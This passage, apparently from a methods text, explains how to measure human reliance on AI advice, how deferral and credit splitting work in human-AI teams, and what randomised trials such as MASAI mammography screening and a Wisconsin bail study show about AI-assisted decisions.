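*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which studies advice from language models, also divides the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that someone follows both equally often. Ana's ratio is 60/25 = 2.4 and Ben's is 100/90 = 1.1. The ratio is convenient, but it doesn't show how often someone follows the model's advice overall. Someone who followed only 6% of good advice and 2.5% of bad advice would also score 2.4.

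Published figures for over-reliance need care because the traditional measure counts every case in which the model and the person's final answer are both wrong. By that count, Ana over-relies in 90 of the model's 150 errors, or 60%. But in 70 of those cases, she had already reached the same wrong answer on her own. The model changed her mind for the worse in only 20 of the 80 cases where it could have, or 25%.

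The names are also confusing. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three naming systems. Dropping a wrong answer for the model's right one is called "appropriate reliance" in one, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which cases each one counted.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on advice appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. A study that reported only over-reliance would capture Ben's over-reliance but not the 52 good answers that Ana rejected.

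Twenty of the 22 experiments had people answer before they saw the advice, because otherwise it's impossible to tell whether someone adopted the model's answer or already agreed with it. Asking for a first answer adds work, and people may try less hard on it if they know help is coming, as the nephrology trial suggested. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used laypeople, so the rates they found are a poor guide to what a bank's officers would do.

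All of these measures depend on who decides what the right answer was. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight sleep specialists mark brief disruptions in overnight recordings, with and without a model. Assisted specialists clearly outperformed unaided ones when the researchers scored them against the clinical standard used to train the model. By that standard, a specialist who moves towards the model's answers tends to look more accurate, even where other experts would have disagreed with both. The researchers also built a second standard from several annotators' combined judgements, which is a sensible check.

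### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose the model is right in 90% of disagreements of a certain kind, and there is no way to tell in advance which ones it will get wrong. The best policy is to follow the model every time. A person who does so will follow all of its bad advice, and the usual measures will count that as over-reliance.

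They instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker, much like the one used to calculate information value. This ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, and chooses the answer more likely to be right. The person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they follow the model. This level is too high or too low only if it differs from the ideal decision-maker's.

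The method then finds out how much each kind of mistake costs:

1. Calculate the baseline, which is the result of always following the better party.
2. Calculate the benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's result.
3. Calculate what the ideal decision-maker would achieve if they had to follow the model exactly as often as the real person did, but could still choose the best cases in which to do so.
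4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the benchmark. This is the reliance loss, the cost of following the model too often or too rarely.
5. Subtract the person's actual result from the result of step 3. This is the discrimination loss, the cost of following the model in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark to compare experiments that have different amounts of room for improvement.

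Suppose an ideal loan officer can always tell who is right. They follow the model in 130 of the 210 disagreements, or 62%, and get 930 cases right. Ana follows the model in 98 disagreements. An ideal officer limited to following it 98 times would do so only when it was right and would keep all 80 of their own correct answers. Together with the 720 correct cases outside the disagreements, that gives 720 + 98 + 80 = 898. Ben follows the model in 202 disagreements, so an ideal officer who followed it that often would have to accept 72 wrong answers along with the 130 right ones.

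| Correct decisions | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal officer | 930 | 930 |
| Ideal officer who follows the model as often as this person | 898 | 858 |
| Actual result | 858 | 858 |
| Reliance loss | 32 | 72 |
| Discrimination loss | 40 | 0 |

Ana follows the model somewhat too rarely, but she loses more by choosing the wrong cases to overrule, so telling her to trust it more would fix only the smaller problem. All of Ben's loss comes from following the model too often. His discrimination loss is zero because he was right all eight times he overruled it, but eight cases are little evidence of how well he would choose if the bank persuaded him to overrule it 80 times.

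The benchmark of 930 is also optimistic, since nobody can always tell who is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower version. For the upper one, which is 930 here, they assume that the details of each past case are enough to reveal the answer. For the lower one, they group similar cases and use the party that usually does better in each group. This would give 890 if self-employment were the only useful way to group the cases.

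Applying the method to three earlier experiments changed the interpretation of each. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The model was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from also having the participants' answers, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementarity with any interface.

In another study, people answered questions from a law school admission test with a model about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either people or the model alone, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning people to trust the model less would not have fixed this, so Guo and colleagues suggest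 explanations that show where the model tends to be right.

In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the model's prediction and people who saw it from the start. In the reanalysis, answering first reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss, opposing effects that the accuracy comparison had not shown.

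The method is most useful for choosing what to fix. It can't show whether a person with a high discrimination loss has misjudged the model or themselves, and Guo and colleagues expect that a change aimed at one loss will usually affect the other. The method also assumes that the final decision is one of the two original answers. This suits a yes-or-no loan decision, but not a house valuation that falls between two estimates. The assumption also fails in the cases *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* describes, where the exchange between the person and the model leads to a new answer.

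### The effect of deferring cases

When a routing rule divides the cases between people and a model, nobody revises an answer, so reliance measures don't apply. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) uses potential outcomes, a method researchers also use to evaluate drugs and public policies.

Each case has two potential outcomes: the result if the person decides it and the result if the model does. If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then

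effect of deferring a case = person's score − model's score

Deferring a case to a person has an effect of +1 if only the person would be right, −1 if only the model would be, and 0 if both would be right or both wrong. The organisation can learn both outcomes for every deferred case by running the model on it without using the answer. The average effect on deferred cases is the person's accuracy on them minus the model's. Deferral is easier to study than a drug, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes.

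This effect has a simple relationship to the team's overall result. Suppose the rule defers d of n cases.

- Team's correct decisions = model's correct decisions on the kept cases + person's correct decisions on the deferred cases
- Model-alone correct decisions = model's correct decisions on the kept cases + model's correct decisions on the deferred cases

When we subtract the second line from the first, the kept cases cancel out. What remains is the person's correct decisions on the deferred cases minus the model's, which is d times the effect. Dividing by n gives

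change in accuracy = (d / n) × effect on deferred cases

In the skin example, the doctor raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on the lesions they read, but they read only 10% of the lesions, so the team's overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points. A manager who saw only the 2.5 points might conclude that the doctor hardly matters.

A rule that deferred half of the lesions, with an effect of 5 points on those lesions, would also raise overall accuracy by 2.5 points. But it would take 20 readings to prevent each error, compared with four under the original rule. Any claim about improved accuracy therefore needs to include the share deferred. An auditor who has that share and the two overall accuracies can work out the effect (for the original rule, 2.5 ÷ 0.10 = 25 points) without seeing any of the model's individual answers.

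The number of deferred cases limits how precisely the effect can be estimated. If the doctor's and the model's errors on the 100 unpigmented lesions are unrelated, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 points. The 900 lesions that the model kept do not narrow this range.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. On photographs of galaxies, the most accurate method raised the team's accuracy above the model's when the model decided 80% or 90% of cases. Neither effect on the deferred cases (6.8 and 9.6 points) was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that deferral wouldn't improve on full automation.

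That conclusion is a little too strong. It is fairer to say that the data left the benefit uncertain. Because the study tested 665 effects, it required a p-value below about 0.00008 for each one. The two galaxy effects had p-values of 0.047 and 0.036, which would narrowly have passed the usual threshold of 0.05 in a study with one planned test. Deferring made the results worse when the model decided less than 70% of the cases.

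On chest X-rays showing possible airspace opacity, deferral had a clear effect. It reached 20.9 points when the model decided 80% of cases, equivalent to about 4 points of team accuracy. For male patients, the benefit was statistically significant and peaked at 26.2 points, while the estimates for female patients were positive but smaller, and none was statistically significant.

A hospital should take this seriously, because the overall figure didn't show it. But a significant result for men and a non-significant one for women don't establish that the effects differ. The test set had only about 880 X-rays, and the roughly 175 deferred at the peak were split between men and women. The hospital would need to test the difference between the sexes directly, with more cases, before concluding that the rule helps only men.

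The calculation also assumes that deferring one case doesn't change the result on another. This may be wrong, since people's accuracy in Pesenti's galaxy experiment depended on the mix of images they received. The measured effect still describes what happened under the current rule, but it may be different under a rule that sends people a different mix.

### When the model's answers on deferred cases are missing

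Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases are unavailable. A supplier may refuse to give them to an outside auditor, or each run of the model may be expensive. When a hospital lets a model take over some of its doctors' cases, the doctors' answers are missing instead, because no doctor reads those cases.

Palomba and colleagues suggest using regression discontinuity in these situations. Most routing rules give each case a score and defer those above a threshold to a person. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, apart from who decides them. Suppose a rule defers lesions that score 0.70 or more to a doctor. If the model is right on 68% of lesions just below 0.70 and the doctor is right on 74% of those just above, the doctor is an estimated 6 percentage points more accurate than the model on borderline lesions.

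The jump also shows which way to move the threshold. If the doctor's readings were free, the rule should defer more when the jump is positive, because the doctor is then better than the model on borderline cases, and less when it is negative. Since readings have a cost, the jump at the best threshold should equal that cost. A clinic that counts the cost of one reading as 0.05 of an error should therefore aim for a jump of 5 points.

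The method assumes that if the doctor handled every case, or the model did, accuracy would change smoothly with the score. This would fail if staff could move difficult cases across the threshold, because the cases on either side would then differ in other ways. It could also fail if people concentrate harder on cases they know the model has deferred, as Bondi's participants seemed to. The jump in accuracy at the threshold would then include the effect of the extra effort and overstate how well the doctor would do on similar cases in an ordinary queue.

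Nobody can prove the assumption, because it concerns the missing answers, but three checks can expose a problem. The number of cases shouldn't jump at the threshold. Neither should anything settled before the routing decision, such as the patient's age. And the same calculation at a made-up threshold, where the routing doesn't change, should find no effect.

The method's biggest drawback is low statistical power, because it uses only cases near the threshold. With 50 cases on each side and both parties right about 70% of the time, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The method worked well on the large synthetic dataset, where the estimated effect changed from negative to positive around the threshold that gave the team its highest accuracy. On the real datasets, most estimates weren't statistically significant. Running the model on the deferred cases is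 a better option for clinics that can do it.

### The routing rule as a contributor

The effect on deferred cases seems to measure the doctor's contribution, but part of it belongs to the rule that chose the cases. The skin example shows how much:

| Arrangement | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Model decides every lesion | 850 |
| Doctor decides 100 lesions chosen at random | 845 on average |
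| Doctor decides the 100 unpigmented lesions | 875 |

The doctor is less accurate than the model overall, so giving them random cases loses 5 correct decisions. Choosing the cases well gains 30. The same doctor, doing the same number of readings, can make the team worse or better than the model alone, depending on which cases they read.

This matters when deferral adds nothing, because the clinic may blame its doctors when the rule is sending them the wrong lesions. The clinic can distinguish between these explanations by comparing the rule with random deferral. It can estimate the result of random deferral from the small random sample of cases that it should already be sending to the doctor, as suggested earlier.

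The comparison can also show that a rule's choices add nothing. Suppose that another clinic's doctor is right on 95% of lesions of every kind, and its model is right on 85% of every kind. Deferring 100 lesions to the doctor would raise accuracy by 1 point whichever ones the rule chose. The clinic could get the same improvement by choosing lesions at random, so it would have no reason to pay a supplier for the routing.

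### Splitting the credit

The doctor and the rule together add 25 correct decisions to the model's 850. Neither adds anything useful without the other, so the 25 are a joint contribution.

The best-known method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. To calculate it, we build the team one member at a time, record how much each addition changes the result, and average each member's changes over every possible order. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) lists four conditions and says that only this method satisfies all four: the shares add up to the total, members who always make the same difference get equal shares, a member who never makes a difference gets nothing, and if we combine two separate games, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

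In the skin example, adding the doctor first changes the result by −5, because without the rule the doctor gets random lesions. Adding the rule then gains 30. In the other order, the rule gains nothing by itself, because it has nobody to send cases to, and the doctor then gains 25. The averages are:

- Doctor: (−5 + 25) / 2 = 10
- Rule: (30 + 0) / 2 = 15

These figures depend on our assumption about what happens to a doctor without a rule. If we assume instead that the clinic would send that doctor no lesions, the doctor and the rule get 12.5 each, even though their work is the same.

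The Shapley value is even less helpful when the team is just one person and one model. To apply it to Ana, we have to decide what a team with no members would score, so we assume 500, the score from tossing coins. Ana alone gets 800 right, the model alone 850 and the two together 858. Ana's share is (300 + 8) / 2 = 154 and the model's is (350 + 58) / 2 = 204. Ben's totals match Ana's, so he gets the same share, because the calculation uses only the totals. The model's share is 50 higher than either officer's because it gets 50 more right when each works alone.

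The bank is also likely to ask whether it should keep somebody, and the shares don't measure that. It should instead compare the team's results with and without that person. Removing Ana and keeping the model would result in 8 fewer correct decisions, although her share is 154, because most of that share comes from applications that the model would have decided correctly without her.

Splitting credit is easier when every member is software, because a developer can run every possible combination. Three members have 8 combinations, and five have 32. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) checks a new method against the Shapley value in a team of three AI agents that handle separate parts of a medical task without influencing one another. A doctor and a model that respond to each other lack this independence, and the doctor can't repeat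 the same patient's case without remembering the first attempt.

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) tried to trace credit through a series of decisions. They simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one case where the treatment failed, they estimated that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at one step and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. They attributed about 46% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition. They used the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI.

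This considers not only who made the fatal choice, but also whether later decisions might have rescued the patient or made things worse. But different causal models can fit the same records perfectly and imply different answers about what would have happened. The researchers choose between them by making assumptions about how chance affects the patient and the decisions, and a hospital couldn't confirm those assumptions from its data. The method is useful for studying a team's weaknesses in a simulation, but it would be an unreliable basis for blaming a real clinician.

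*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) instead measures the person's share of influence over what the combined system does. Ben's final answer differs from the model's in only 8 of 1,000 cases and Ana's in 112, so Ben clearly has less influence. A bank could use this measure to detect when an officer's approval has become a formality. But it doesn't show whether the officer improves decisions, since an officer who overruled the model at random would also have a lot of influence. The initial version of the ResQu model also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable, which is doubtful when staff are still learning how to use a model.

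### Tracing contributions through a conversation

All these methods need separate answers from the person and the model, or at least a record of who decided each case. A long conversation with a language model may provide neither. For example, a doctor might mention a patient's symptoms, the model might ask whether the patient lives alone, and the doctor might then add a home visit to the plan. The doctor wrote that part of the plan, but might not have thought of it without the model's question.

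Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, introduced a method called CoTrace in May that tries to record this kind of influence. It uses language models to analyse the log of a conversation in four steps:

1. Identify what the pair is trying to produce, and break each message into separate actions, such as making a request or supplying a draft.
2. List the specific requirements that the result has to meet, and record who created, changed or deleted each one.
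3. Judge which earlier actions led to each requirement, either directly or by prompting the other party to think of it.
4. Add up each party's influence, keeping the shaping of goals separate from carrying out the work.

The researchers checked samples by hand and found that each part of the analysis was more than 90% accurate. They then applied it to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models did 96% to 99% of the work of carrying out tasks but only 11% to 26% of the work of shaping goals. They contributed a larger share of the detailed requirements than of the overall aims. The conversations used older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and none of the four categories covered medical or legal decisions, so the percentages may not apply to a doctor using a current model.

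The shares also depend heavily on how people use the model and how the software is designed. In simulated conversations, the assistant introduced 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave vaguer instructions. Making the assistant send a message before it used a tool raised its share from 24.5% to 42.9%. A high share for a hospital's model might therefore reflect the doctors' instructions or the software's design.

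Contributing a larger share didn't mean a better result. The number of requirements a session produced had almost no correlation with output quality (−0.002). CoTrace can help show where an idea came from, but the hospital would still need outcomes and baselines to tell whether the idea improved the decision.

People seem to misjudge their own part in conversations with a language model. Ten participants planned a trip with a model, rated the contributions, and rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their average rating of how much of the work they had carried out themselves fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine of the ten said they noticed something new about the collaboration. The researchers acknowledge that participants may partly have adjusted their ratings to match the scores on the screen, which would be another case of people following a model's answer.

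People can broadly agree about what happened and still disagree about the credit. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review how students had used a language model for an assignment. They identified broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student a score of 0 while the other left the same student's score at 100.

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that a record of contributions is evidence about credit and accountability but can't settle either, because both depend on the norms of the setting. In one of Ye's examples, a scientist reviews a paper with a model's help. A log can show that the model was the first to raise an objection, but not whether the reviewer checked the objection and could defend it or simply passed it on.

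Using these records to judge staff may also make the records less accurate. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where many journalists used AI for drafting and translation but were reluctant to tell colleagues because it could make them look lazy or less professional. If a hospital marked doctors down for every suggestion they took from a model, some would consult a private chatbot and enter its answer as their own. The log would then record the model's idea as the doctor's, and any measure of reliance based on the doctor's "first" answer would also be wrong.

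## Testing the pairing in trials

A randomised trial can show how the same patients or defendants would have fared, on average, without the model, because only chance determines which cases get the model's help. Records of who decided what can't show this, although they can show how a team reached its results. How much a trial reveals about the person and the model separately depends on what the researchers assign at random.

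### What each design can show

The simplest design tests augmentation by having the same professionals decide every case but showing them the model's advice on only a random half. If results in the two halves differ by more than chance would explain, showing the advice caused the difference. The design doesn't separate the effect of the advice's content from the effect of the interruption, since a judge who sees a risk score may learn something from the number or may simply look at the file again. The judge may also apply lessons from the advised cases to the others, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning professionals, instead of cases, to receive advice or not, as in the clinician trials with language models, but then they need many professionals because some are more skilled than others.

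Other trials assign each patient or clinic to either the entire old workflow or the entire new one. This gives a health service the comparison it needs to choose between them. But a new workflow usually changes several things at once, and the trial measures only their combined effect. If the trial assigns whole clinics, the number of clinics also limits how precisely it can measure that effect, however many patients each clinic treats.

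Testing complementarity also requires a model-alone baseline, which doesn't always need extra patients. When a trial uses written cases with known diagnoses, researchers can run the model on the same cases and score its answers. This is harder in screening, because when only the model suspects a cancer, doctors can't confirm it unless somebody calls the woman back.

In the ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists and a model read the same mammograms, and the radiologists couldn't see the model's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an exam went to a consensus conference if the model's score was above a set threshold, even if no radiologist had selected it. The researchers could then compare several combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that, compared with two radiologists,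 one radiologist plus the model found 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval: no change to 9% more), and the model alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more).

These intervals are narrow because every combination was tested on the same women. But the radiologists never saw the model's output, so the study can't show how they would have responded to it. The word "alone" is also not quite accurate, because exams that the model flagged still went to the conference.

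| What the researchers assign | What the trial can show | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, to advice or no advice | Whether showing the advice improves decisions | The advice itself and the prompt to look again |
| Patients or clinics, to the old or new workflow | Whether the new workflow is safe and worthwhile | Every change that the new workflow makes |
| Cases, to the person, the team or the model | Whether the team beats both baselines | The team's good and bad reasons for following the model |

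### The final results of MASAI

In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the model scored each exam from 1 to 10, and only exams that scored 10 got a second reading, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The model also marked suspicious areas on the images.

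The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose within about two years of a clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) gives the final results. The table also includes the number of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and the detection rates the trial team published earlier.

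| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This non-inferiority trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, or about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. The top of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed.

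AI support cut the reading work by 44%, so a programme can save nearly half of its readings without many more interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc said so in a headline and ecancer reported that AI reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The 12% is a difference of 11 cancers among almost 106,000 women. If the two workflows were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in about 41% of trials of this size. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction.

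*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction non-significant. Reports of 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers (43 against 59) need at least as much caution because, as Contemporary OB/GYN noted, the trial was too small to compare types of interval cancer formally.

The rise in sensitivity *was* statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support, this gives

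6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 that radiologists found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. This suggests that most of the extra cancers wouldn't otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some might have been found at the next screening, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Counting the cancers found at the women's next screening would help settle this, because the AI group should have fewer if radiologists had simply found them earlier.

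The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the model's sorting of exams and how much from its marking of images. Nearly all of the saved work must come from sorting, because marking an image doesn't remove a reading. The extra cancers found are harder to explain. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to them, or radiologists may have looked harder at exams the model had sorted as high-risk. Sorting may even have caused some cancers to be missed, by removing the second reader from most exams, with the marks more than making up for the loss.

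Separating these would take four groups: sorting only, marking only, both and neither. The answer matters to a service with plenty of radiologists, which might do best to keep two readers and add the marks. It also matters to anyone averaging across trials. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study into one detection ratio of 1.13, but advises against using it because the three trials were designed to answer different questions.

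### Selective labels and bail

Many cancers that a screening programme misses eventually cause symptoms, but selective labels permanently hide one kind of error in bail decisions. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, can release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. New arrests of people on signature bonds are visible, but nobody can count how many people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. A judge could lower the rearrest rate among people on signature bonds by demanding cash from nearly everyone, so that rate can't substitute for the missing count.

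Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a trial can still measure how a recommendation *changes* both kinds of error. Suppose a judge decides 2,000 cases and sees the model's recommendation in a random half of them. These figures are invented:

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 180 | 160 | −20 |
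| Signature bond, not arrested again | 570 | 580 | +10 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |

The method has four steps:

1. Count the people on signature bonds who were arrested again. The recommendation reduced these visible errors by 20.
2. Count the people on signature bonds who were not. There were 10 more of them.
3. Use the random assignment to work out the invisible errors. On average, both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and each of them got either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. If 10 more got a signature bond, 10 fewer must have got unnecessary cash bail.
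4. Add the two changes, after deciding how bad an unnecessary demand for cash is compared with a release that leads to an arrest. Call this ratio ℓ.

The result is

change in loss = change in bonds followed by arrest − ℓ × change in bonds not followed by arrest

If the two errors are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and the recommendation prevents 20 + 10 = 30 errors per 1,000 cases. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many people in either group faced unnecessary cash bail.

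The calculation rests on several assumptions. Whether the judge sees the recommendation must be random, or at least depend only on things the researchers have recorded, and every kind of case must have some chance of being in either group. The recommendation must also affect the person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge told someone their risk score and the person behaved differently as a result. Seeing recommendations in some cases must not change the judge's decisions in others. The researchers analysed only first-arrest cases to make this last assumption more plausible, but a judge might still learn from the recommendations over time.

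The definition of an error is also narrow. Some people pay cash bail and go home, but cash bail counts as correct if the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if they would also have committed it after paying bail.

### What the bail trial found

In the real trial, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of 1,891 cases. The assessment uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation somewhat more often when it was shown (75.5% of cases) than when it wasn't (69.9%). But showing the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error.

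The trial had no group in which the score decided alone. The researchers could still calculate what it would have recommended in every case, which was enough to put limits on how well it would have done. The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the counts for the 943 cases in which the judge saw no recommendation:

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
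|---|---|---|
| Judge sets signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Where the judge and the score agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In the 195 cases where only the score recommended cash bail, we know how the person behaved on a signature bond. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of these people were arrested again. The score would have been right about those 50 and wrong about the other 145. In the 89 cases where only the judge chose cash bail, we don't know which was right, so we make the comparison twice, first assuming the judge was right in all 89 and then assuming the score was.

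| Change if the score decided instead of the judge | Best case for the score | Worst case for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | 56 more | 145 more |
| Signature bonds followed by arrest | 50 fewer | 39 more |
| All errors | 6 more | 184 more |

For unnecessary cash bail, the score does clearly worse even in its best case. For signature bonds followed by arrest, it could be better or worse. The cases in which the judge saw the recommendation help narrow these limits because more of the outcomes are known. In those cases, the judge set signature bonds for 89% of the people for whom the score recommended one, compared with 85% when the judge didn't see the recommendation.

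The actual results follow the same pattern. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge's decisions did, with no clear difference in how often signature bonds were followed by a new crime. The judge was clearly better if unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. For violent crime, that threshold was only 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data couldn't show which was better, and the score was never clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

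The method needs only a decision for each case, so researchers can apply it to a model that had no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama3, an open-source language model, the same information the score uses and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's and included more unnecessary cash bail.

These findings come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and interim results can change. In MASAI, for instance, the improvement in detection narrowly missed statistical significance among the first 80,033 women (p = 0.052), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, but became clear once the researchers had results for everyone. The comparison also tests only one cut-off between signature bonds and cash bail, and a county could make the recommendations more lenient without changing the underlying score. Finally, the trial involved only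 one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, so even with more cases it can't show how much other judges would gain from the recommendations.

### Child-protection trials

Grimon and Mills ran their own trial in child protection, where researchers can observe outcomes for everyone. Workers can't investigate every reported family, but hospitals record children's injuries whether or not there was an investigation.

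In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers choose about 30% of child welfare reports to investigate. In a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for randomly selected households. The score used the family's past contact with services to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It did not use the current allegation, which the team had just heard. Families reported again stayed in the same group, because otherwise many control families would eventually have received a score.

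Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower when teams had access to the score, but this wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). An earlier abstract of *Better Together?* reported a 29% reduction. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, though other methods gave similar results. The evidence is promising, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

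The score seems to have made teams better at recognising which children were safe. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate had fewer hospital visits related to harm afterwards than those whom teams without it had passed over. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores, so an analyst who looked only at how often they followed the score might have concluded that they were ignoring it.

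The trial can't fully separate the effect of the information in the score from the effect of being reminded to consider a family's history. Workers tried and failed to look up the score for 11% of the children in the score group, and those children did about as well as the control group, which hints that the score itself mattered.

State law ruled out deciding by the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated limits on how well automation would have done, as in the bail trial. They assumed that automation would mean investigating the 30% of children at highest predicted risk. If a team had investigated a child outside that group, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours automation. For children in the group whom the teams had not investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Under realistic assumptions, the teams with access to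 the score did better than this generous version of automation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper's abstract says that the combination would outperform automation, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. A fairer summary is that the trial gives no reason to expect automation to do better.

A second trial found a benefit through a different mechanism. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment.

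Later reports are a weaker outcome than hospital visits, however. There may be fewer reports about a family simply because the child is in foster care and no longer lives there. In Colorado, the number of later reports didn't change significantly even though harm-related hospital visits fell. Together, the two trials are good evidence that a risk score can improve these decisions, but they don't show that staff should follow the score more closely.

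### A checklist for reading a trial

1. Which groups did the researchers compare? Look for a model-alone group, or at least limits on how the model would have done. If the new workflow has several parts, look for groups that received only some of them.
2. Who knew which group a case was in? Professionals can't be unaware of advice they are reading, but patients and defendants can, and so can whoever records the outcome. The Colorado workers knew about the trial, which makes it reassuring that the outcomes came from hospitals.
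3. Who chose the cases, and did anyone remove some afterwards? MASAI took women from an ordinary screening programme, so its mix of cases was realistic. The Colorado researchers excluded 544 children whose cases went to an overflow meeting that didn't use the tool. This is harmless only if the group a child was in had no influence on which meeting handled the case.
4. What was the main outcome, and did the researchers choose it in advance? An outcome that matters to patients or families is worth more than agreement with experts. If the decision determines who has a known outcome, check how the researchers dealt with selective labels.
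5. How long did they follow people? Two years is enough to count interval cancers but too short to show whether fewer women die. In Colorado, children who entered the trial late had little time to reach a hospital before the data ended, which may explain why the score had no apparent effect in the last quarter of the sample.
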